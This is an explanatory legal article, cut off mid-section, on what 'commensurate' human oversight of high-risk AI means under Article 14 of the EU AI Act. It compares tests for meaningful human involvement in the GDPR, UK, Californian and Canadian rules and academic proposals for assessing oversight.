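# Human oversight of high-risk AI: what "commensurate" oversight means and how it is assessed

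## What does the EU AI Act require, and from whom?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches over an AI system while it runs and can correct it, overrule it or switch it off. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is making this a legal duty in the European Union for "high-risk" systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules get stricter as the potential harm grows. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, counts nine banned practices, including social scoring, while a spam filter faces almost no obligations. High-risk systems are lawful, but their makers must meet design requirements, including human oversight, before selling them.

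Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act contains no scale for working out how much oversight is commensurate.

The same rule covers an insulin pump that sets its own doses and a system that decides, or helps decide, who receives social aid. A mistake by the aid system may leave a family without income for months, but a case handler probably has days to notice it. The pump's wearer can be in danger within hours of a mistake, quite possibly while asleep.

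### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The second applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, policing and access to public benefits.

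The insulin pump falls under the first route because Annex I lists the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, a news report from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory affairs, includes AI that regulates dosing in an infusion pump among its examples. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not in the high-risk class.

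A dosing algorithm that can deliver far too much insulin is clearly a safety component, even if its manufacturer argues that automatic dosing is only a convenience. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance optimisation from the definition of a safety component. However, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health.

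For social aid, point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits. Such a system can be high-risk even if a human signs the decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives as one example a high-risk system that works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much and for how long, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. A system that only flags applications for possible fraud and passes them to a person is also high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

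Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or merely prepare an assessment. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were open for consultation until 23 July 2026, treat a tool that translates applications as exempt. They also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports, as long as the case handler has to review the relevant information in the original reports. Human review can therefore help keep a tool with a limited role out of the high-risk class, which gives providers a reason to describe their product's role as limited. Systems that profile people, meaning those that process personal data automatically to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, never qualify for the exemption.

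### Provider and deployer

The Act places most duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. For the benefits system, the provider would typically be a software company and the deployer a public agency. An agency that builds its own system is both, because an organisation that builds a system purely for internal use still counts as a provider, according to a National Law Review guide for executives.

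The pump's manufacturer is plainly the provider, but it is less clear who the deployer is. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity, which describes a patient who wears a pump at home. A clinic that prescribes the pump and follows the patient's data might count as the deployer, but it is debatable whether the clinic uses the system "under its authority". Either way, the Act places no oversight duty on the patient, who is the only person near the pump at night. What the patient can do then depends largely on what the manufacturer designed.

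### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* carries the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. It has five paragraphs.

Under the basic duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This includes providing suitable human-machine interface tools, which are the screens, alerts and controls through which a person deals with the system. An interface that lets a case handler click "approve" but doesn't show why the system recommended a refusal would probably not meet the requirement that oversight be effective.

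Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Oversight has to address the risks of normal use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers departures from the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. This arguably includes a case handler accepting every recommendation unread when the system's instructions call for individual review.

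Paragraph 2 also ties oversight in particular to risks that persist after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and robustness. Engineers call these residual risks. A provider cannot sell a badly tested benefits system and rely on case handlers to correct its mistakes, because the testing requirements apply even when people oversee the system.

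Paragraph 3 contains the "commensurate" clause, with its three reference points of risk, autonomy and context. It then names two types of oversight measure, and providers may use either or both:

- measures that the provider identifies and, when technically feasible, builds into the system before it goes on the market, such as a dose limit on the pump that the algorithm cannot exceed;
- measures that the provider identifies before that point but that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a second case handler rechecks a sample of refusals.

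The provider identifies the measures in both cases, so the software company has to think through how a benefits office will work before selling to one. Since the choice is "either one or both", the company can also leave much of the checking to the office.

Paragraph 4 turns to the overseer, the person whom the deployer assigns to the job. The provider must supply the system in such a way that this person is able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

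- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system puts out;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
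- (e) intervene while the system is running, or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The five points in paragraph 4 are not equally easy to check. Points (d) and (e) concern controls, and an inspector can check whether a button exists and works. Points (a) to (c) concern the overseer's thinking. The wording on automation bias is also rather weak, since it requires only that the overseer be able to remain *aware* of the tendency. Whether awareness does much to reduce the bias is an empirical question, and paragraph 4 does not require overseers to catch a given share of errors.

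For the pump, a sensible "safe state" under point (e) would be something like a return to a fixed background dose that a doctor has set in advance, together with an alarm. Many machines are safe when switched off, but a person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin around the clock, so a pump that simply stops replaces one danger with another.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing data such as faces on a camera feed with a database. It does not cover one-to-one verification, such as a phone checking its owner's face. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium used such a system to identify banned visitors, two trained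 staff members would each have to confirm a match before a steward turned anyone away.

The requirement that two people separately verify a match does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception needs a basis in law, so a police force cannot decide for itself that two checks are too many. Still, it covers the fields where one would most expect to find biometric identification, and where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

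The only amount of oversight that Article 14 specifies is "at least two" people. The article doesn't specify how long they should look or how often they may be wrong. For every other high-risk system, including the benefits software and the pump, it sets no numerical requirements, such as a maximum caseload per overseer, a minimum time per decision, or an error rate.

### What the deployer owes under Article 26

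The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is probably the easiest of these to grant on paper and withhold in practice. A case handler who has to justify each override to a manager, but never has to justify agreeing with the system, may have little real power to disagree.

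Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which makes the second type of measure in Article 14(3) binding on them. They may organise their own staff and resources to carry out those measures. They must monitor the system in operation, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. A benefits agency must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

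The 2026 amendments relaxed the general duty on "AI literacy". Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 did not change, so an agency that puts an untrained clerk in charge of oversight cannot use the relaxed rule as an excuse. Fines for most breaches of the high-risk obligations run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the National Law Review.

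### In the loop, on the loop, in command

People who write about oversight often classify it by the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect, like a case handler who must sign every refusal of aid. With a human *on* the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each decision. Someone whose insulin pump sounds an alarm when glucose drops is roughly in this position. A human *in command* decides whether, when and how to use the system and watches its overall effects, as the head of the benefits agency might do without opening individual files.

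Article 14 uses none of these terms. Its two-person rule amounts to a human-in-the-loop requirement, since no action may follow until people have confirmed the match. Otherwise the article does not prescribe any of the three arrangements, and the choice depends on what "commensurate" means for the particular system.

### How a provider shows that it complies

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the design requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Depending on the system, the provider carries it out alone or involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to do this work. Section 2 includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so an assessment before sale covers whether people can oversee the benefits system, but not whether a particular agency will staff that oversight properly.

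A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. This is very useful for a requirement as open as "commensurate" oversight, because the provider no longer has to defend its own interpretation of the word from scratch.

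### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products under Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26. These articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of Annex I. The European Union gave late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as its main reasons for the delay.

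A system already on the market before its new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and manufacturers may keep selling new units of the unchanged model. A pump model that first went on sale in 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

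The requirements for the pump may still change. The 2026 regulation allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. A separate reform of medical device law, which is not yet law, may go further. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework for such products. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that the two laws duplicate, and asked for rules tailored to AI devices. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană reported in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* that the committee also wants health institutions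 to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

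## When does the law count human involvement as meaningful?

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it gives no test for distinguishing someone who makes the decision from someone who only signs it. Laws on automated decisions have had to make this distinction for longer, because several of them apply only where no human is really involved. If any signature counted as human involvement, a benefits agency could avoid these laws by paying someone to click "approve".

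Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in the United Kingdom and California, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules on automated decisions, so the person affected loses the rights those rules provide. But under the AI Act and Canada's directive for federal departments, the system remains subject to their rules however good the reviewer is.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

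Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of social aid has legal effects. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

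Much therefore depends on the meaning of "solely". Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 rule out token involvement. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised the shared position. Reviewers must have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, have actual influence on the decision, and weigh the recommendation against all the available data and any additional factors. Someone who "routinely" applies the system's recommendations does not count. The summary sets no minimum time for a review, though nobody can weigh much data in a few seconds.

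The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on Article 22 in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use. In a social aid case, one such factor might be an eviction notice the applicant received after applying.

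In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €825 million, almost 2% of its worldwide turnover for 2025, for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, as the law firm Mills & Reeve reports in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The question of human involvement was easy to settle because no human assessed the deactivations. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* concludes from the case that a nominal review, or routine approval of a system's recommendations, is unlikely to be enough either.

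The harder case is a human who does decide but relies heavily on a score. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in December 2023, in the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A loan applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when it agrees to, carries out or ends a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

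Under the judgment, the score counts as the decision if bank clerks hardly ever ignore it, even if they have full authority to do so. It is debatable how far this applies when one organisation both runs the software and employs the reviewer. The court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank did not know how the score was produced, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have had to explain it to the applicant. That argument is weaker for a benefits agency with its own system, which can't claim that another organisation holds the explanation. But the court also wanted to stop organisations from circumventing Article 22 by splitting a decision into steps, and that concern applies equally to a single agency.

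### The United Kingdom: meaningful involvement in every decision

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since rewritten it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Secretary of State can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so a government could loosen or tighten the test without a new Act.

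For now the detail comes from the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). Under the draft, the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
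- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to each decision about each person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The involvement also has to come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. In one of the draft's examples of involvement that counts, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness.

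The ICO applied this standard to employers in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment. Most of the employers thought their tools merely supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The decisions on successful candidates in the same process may well have had meaningful human involvement.

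Only an organisation that fails the UK test for meaningful human involvement must provide the safeguards for automated decisions: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. It may usually go ahead if it provides them, which makes the UK more permissive than the EU. The exception is decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, where full automation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or a legal basis. Decisions about many disability benefits would fall under that exception.

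Human review that people can request after a decision is separate from involvement in making it, and ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls it "intervention". A benefits office that lets software decide and reviews only the complaints provides intervention, but each original decision is still solely automated. Even when these rules don't apply, *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), notes that wider data protection law or public-sector rules will often require human review and transparency.

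The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. An officer who could have objected but never looked would pass this test, though a hiring manager would fail the ordinary test for doing the same.

The ICO planned to finish its guidance in the summer of 2026 and follow it with a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

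### California: the reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority

California's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses, so they don't cover a public benefits office. The state's privacy regulator adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* (2025).

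The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, from the law firm Faegre Drinker, quotes the three-part definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

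A business that meets all three conditions avoids the duties, and a National Law Review article calls this the "human involvement" exception. Consumers then have no right under these rules to opt out of the technology or to get information about how the business used it. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, criticised the regulator for narrowing the rules late in the process. An earlier draft also covered technology that "facilitates" human decisions, and the group fears that the opt-out now applies only to tools that fully replace human judgment.

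I think that fear is partly right. A reviewer who only clicks to approve does not meet the definition, so a business can't use one to avoid the opt-out. But a trained reviewer who reads the file, thinks about it and follows the score 99 times out of 100 probably meets it. After SCHUFA, the same pattern could still count as an automated decision in the EU.

### Canada: human involvement by level of impact

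The Canadian government's directive comes closest to a scale for how much human involvement a system needs. Before using a system, a federal department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Level II covers moderate effects that are probably reversible and short-term, and level III covers high effects that last and are hard to reverse.

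The level then determines the human's role. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows systems at levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. Training requirements increase from none at level I to recurring courses at level IV, with a means to verify that staff have completed them. The department's deputy head must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

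On this scale, human involvement is either required or not, and the requirement starts at level III. The 2023 text also contains little about the quality of the final human decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed in November 2024, would fill some of this gap by having humans at the two higher levels review the system's recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and having departments document human overrides and use them to find problems.

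Meaningful human involvement does not exempt a department from Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. It gives the example of a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer.

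### The AI Act: human oversight leaves a system high-risk

The European Commission takes a similar position in its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026. According to the draft, as quoted by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The Act classifies systems by their purpose, which adding a reviewer doesn't change. The Commission also treats human oversight as a requirement that high-risk systems must meet, according to Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms.

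The Commission also wants a narrow reading of the exemptions for tools with a limited role. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version of the guidelines since the consultation closed.

An aid system in the EU is subject to both the GDPR and the AI Act, which can differ in the human involvement they require. If case handlers study each file and often depart from the recommendation, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply, but the system is still high-risk under the AI Act and must meet all of Article 14's requirements. If national law authorises the agency to make fully automated decisions, these can be lawful under the GDPR, but Article 14 would still require someone to oversee the system. That person could supervise the system's operation rather than review each decision.

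The tests for individual decisions don't transfer to all high-risk systems. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every few minutes, for example, leaves no time for a person to review each dose before it takes effect. If a dose counts as a "decision" under data protection law at all, it is solely automated by design, and training the patient or the clinic wouldn't change that. Oversight of the pump has to consist of alarms, limits and the ability to take over.

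### "Meaningful" and "effective"

The words "meaningful" and "effective" often appear together, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines them separately in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is "meaningful" if the person is actively involved in a way that improves the quality of decisions, rather than as a procedural formality, and is able to monitor the system in substance. It is "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, in particular by preventing or reducing harm and promoting fairness.

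The definitions overlap, since both mention better decisions, but the distinction is useful. A case handler can have authority, training and an hour per file and still miss most of the system's errors. The involvement then looks meaningful but is hardly effective. The tests in the GDPR guidelines, the UK draft and the Californian rules mostly concern what the reviewer has and does, and none requires proof that the reviewer improves the results. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, an article in a Spanish journal, makes a related criticism of both EU laws and calls for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works.

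The EDPS does not offer its definitions as legal interpretation. It does advise that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the process is automated and treat the system as if it ran on its own. This advice resembles the SCHUFA reasoning, but the EDPS gives it as a rule of good management.

In her chapter in a 2026 commentary on the AI Act, Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, starts from Article 14 and organises the requirements for effective oversight around three markers. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises them as the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment.

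The other tests mostly leave out the environment, but a poor environment can make the other two markers ineffective. Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Client advisers had the formal power to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

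Fink also doubts that a human reviewer makes decisions safer or fairer just by being there. She argues that people are not good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but can give an affected person a hearing. If so, a benefits agency might gain more from a case handler who talks to applicants than from one who rechecks the system's calculations.

### A caseworker who approves in seconds

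Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency receives 400 recommendations a day. Each shows the applicant's name, "grant" or "refuse", and a one-line reason. The full file is one click away. She has attended a training course and may override any recommendation, but she approves nearly all of them within about ten seconds without opening the file.

She has the authority and perhaps the competence that the GDPR guidelines call for, but she doesn't weigh the data and has almost no influence on the result, so her refusals are very likely solely automated decisions. If so, the agency needs a law that authorises automation and protects applicants, since people who depend on aid can hardly consent freely. Without such a law, the refusals breach Article 22. Even if she opened some files, the recommendation itself could count as the decision under the SCHUFA judgment, as long as she draws strongly on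 it.

In the UK, she is in much the same position as the hiring manager who glances at the red candidates. The ICO would probably treat her decisions as solely automated, but the agency could continue if it gave applicants the four safeguards and met the extra conditions for health data. If she opened the file for every refusal but approved the grants without review, only the grants would still count as solely automated.

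California's rules would not cover her agency. If she sorted job applications for a private company in the same way, she would not meet the second condition, because she reviews and analyses only a single line. From January 2027, the company would have to give applicants the rights that come with automated decisions.

In Canada, whether her involvement is sufficient depends on the system's impact level. At level II, the system could have decided without her, so her speed breaks no rule on human involvement. At level III, she might pass under the 2023 wording, since a human makes the final decision at a fixed point in the process. She would fail under the 2024 proposal because she doesn't check the recommendations for accuracy.

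Under the AI Act, the system is high-risk whether she spends ten seconds or an hour on a case. The provider may have met its obligations if the system lets her understand, question and override the output, although a screen that shows the file only after a click encourages the habit she has fallen into. The agency bears more responsibility, because it has to give overseers the necessary support and 400 cases a day arguably leaves her without it.

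By the EDPS's definitions, her involvement isn't meaningful because it is a formality, and it can't be very effective if she changes almost nothing. Ten seconds can be enough for some tasks, though. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photo shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Confirming that an applicant is over 18 may take a few seconds, but deciding whether irregular income disqualifies a family takes longer.

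On Fink's markers, the caseworker has authority and may have comprehension, but her environment prevents her from using either. More training would not help her much while the quota stays at 400. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (EDPS, May 2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift but leaves the number to the organisation.

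## What could "commensurate" mean?

Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but it does not define "commensurate". Researchers and officials disagree about what to measure oversight against, and have proposed at least five answers: how closely people take part in decisions, how much harm oversight fails to prevent, what it would cost to prevent more, how strong the other safeguards are, or what the affected person has a right to expect.

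### How the word entered the Act

The idea of commensurate oversight predates the use of the word "commensurate" for it. In a 2020 White Paper, the European Commission wrote that the type and intensity of oversight should depend on a system's intended use and its effects on people. Its April 2021 proposal for the Act required effective oversight of high-risk systems but did not specify how much each system needed.

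Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the later changes to the wording. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that added a proportionality test to paragraph 1, requiring that people be able to oversee a system effectively "as proportionate to the risks" it posed. Parliament's version of paragraph 3 added the level of automation and the context. Parliament then negotiated with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and with the Commission. Their provisional agreement removed the test from paragraph 1 and required in paragraph 3 that measures be "commensurate" with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

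Griesel and Matschak equate "commensurate" with proportionality and criticize the negotiators for explaining neither term. But the move from one paragraph to the other may matter. In Parliament's text, the risk determined how effective oversight had to be. In the final text, paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without qualification, and only the measures vary. A lawyer could therefore argue that "commensurate" governs how a provider achieves effective oversight, not how effective that oversight must be. No court can have settled this, because Article 14 does not apply before December 2027.

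The negotiators also dropped an exception to the stop button requirement that Parliament wanted for cases where human interference would increase the risk or make the system perform worse. Griesel and Matschak find this hard to understand, since switching off a system that monitors a patient during an operation could be fatal. The final text requires that the system stop in a safe state, but it doesn't mention that human intervention can itself be dangerous, which matters for several of the readings below.

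### The ladder: more risk, more human involvement

On the simplest reading, riskier systems need more direct human involvement. A human in command is enough for the lowest-risk systems, riskier ones need a human on the loop, and the riskiest need a human in the loop.

An inspector can check this from a description of the workflow, and a provider knows what to build. Some existing rules work this way, including Canada's impact levels and the Act's requirement that two people check biometric matches.

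Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, offer a worked-out version. They score a system on two scales. "Model influence" is the weight that the system's output carries compared with other evidence. "Decision consequence" combines the severity of a possible harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before the harm occurs. A matrix turns the two scores into a risk level, and the risk level determines the human's role:

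| Example | Model influence | Decision consequence | Risk | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving bank loans | High | High | High | In command |
| Predicting which students will struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | In the loop |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Low to medium | On the loop |

Kandikatla and Radeljić call their highest level of oversight "human in command", the name usually given to the lowest level. They mean that a loan officer makes the final decision on each loan, uses the AI only as a support tool, and can pause the system if it proves biased. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body that used the same three terms in its ethics guidelines, meant oversight of a system's overall activity and the power to decide when to use it. If a standard required "human in command" for the riskiest systems without defining it, one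 provider might hire people to review every file, while another might appoint a committee that meets twice a year.

Speed is a bigger problem. Kandikatla and Radeljić apply their scheme to self-driving cars and conclude that safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance need human confirmation or strict human authority. A driver who had to confirm an emergency stop would probably not do so in time to avoid the obstacle. The two accept that human review can cause harmful delay in urgent situations. Their remedy is to keep oversight proportionate to risk, but the high risk is why they required confirmation. The expert group was more cautious, noting that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

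The ladder also measures whether a person is involved, not how well they oversee the system. A caseworker who approves 400 recommendations a day, spending ten seconds on each, is in the loop for every one, so she meets the usual ladder's strictest requirement.

### The threshold: effective enough to reach a required level of risk

A second approach starts from the aim in Article 14(2), to prevent or minimise risks. Under this approach, oversight is commensurate if it reduces the risk to the level the situation requires. The number of people involved and their place in the process matter less.

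Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) this way, as a minimum that the measures have to reach. They then ask what makes an overseer effective, and propose four conditions that must all hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default.
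- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is severely sleep-deprived can't, and nor can someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

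Under the definition Sterz and colleagues adopt, the first three conditions make up moral responsibility, so they describe effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They find the first three conditions reflected in Article 14(4), but hardly anything there about intentions. They also point out that Article 14(4) requires overseers to interpret a system's output but never mentions its input. A caseworker who understands the score perfectly may still miss that the software used last year's income.

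The conditions make it easier to see how an organisation can weaken its own overseers. If staff must file a report each time they override the system, for instance, they may stop overriding it. A hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness has two jobs that can conflict.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight by its results. On their definition it is a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system "sufficiently", and its effectiveness is the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three grades, each more demanding than the last:

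- *Handover:* a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- *Error detection:* a person notices inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- *Synergy:* a person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where human and system together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is the only grade that also takes account of the harm overseers do, for example by replacing correct outputs with incorrect ones.

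Gaube and colleagues also split oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic overseers look at patterns over weeks or months, and retrain the system or change how people use it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, the three might be a radiologist who corrects a report, a developer who notices that accuracy is drifting, and a compliance officer who orders retraining. A provider can therefore reach the required level of oversight with help from people who never see an individual case. But adding people does not always add oversight. When the researchers applied their scheme to a hiring process, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

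The threshold reading takes account of results and fits the text well. Its main weakness is that someone has to supply the threshold. Suppose benefits software wrongly refuses 200 of every 10,000 applicants. Caseworkers have to catch three in four of these wrongful refusals if 50 are acceptable, but only one in four if 150 are. The four conditions and the three grades don't help to choose between 50 and 150. Sterz and colleagues say that how much effectiveness is enough in a given context is an important question, but they leave it aside. The word "sufficiently" in the definition from Gaube and colleagues leaves the same question open.

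### The reasonableness reading: reduce risk until more would cost too much

A provider can nearly always add another safeguard, such as a second reviewer or another alarm. On the reasonableness reading, oversight is commensurate once the burden of any further safeguard would be too great for the harm it would prevent. This gives a rule for when to stop adding safeguards without setting a fixed threshold.

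The literature behind it is mostly about risk management (Article 9) rather than oversight (Article 14). This literature is still relevant to Article 14 because oversight is meant to deal with residual risk in particular, and Article 9 sets how much residual risk a provider may leave.

The Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), written during the negotiations, argues that this requirement is unworkable, mainly using evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to the risk management standard for devices because it treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test from safety regulation that takes cost into account. The standards body ISO, together with the Commission, then clarified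 that economic considerations were not allowed in Europe. The industry group for notified bodies reported that manufacturers no longer knew how far they had to reduce risks. Some consultants advised their clients to keep calculating costs and benefits, but in a separate document.

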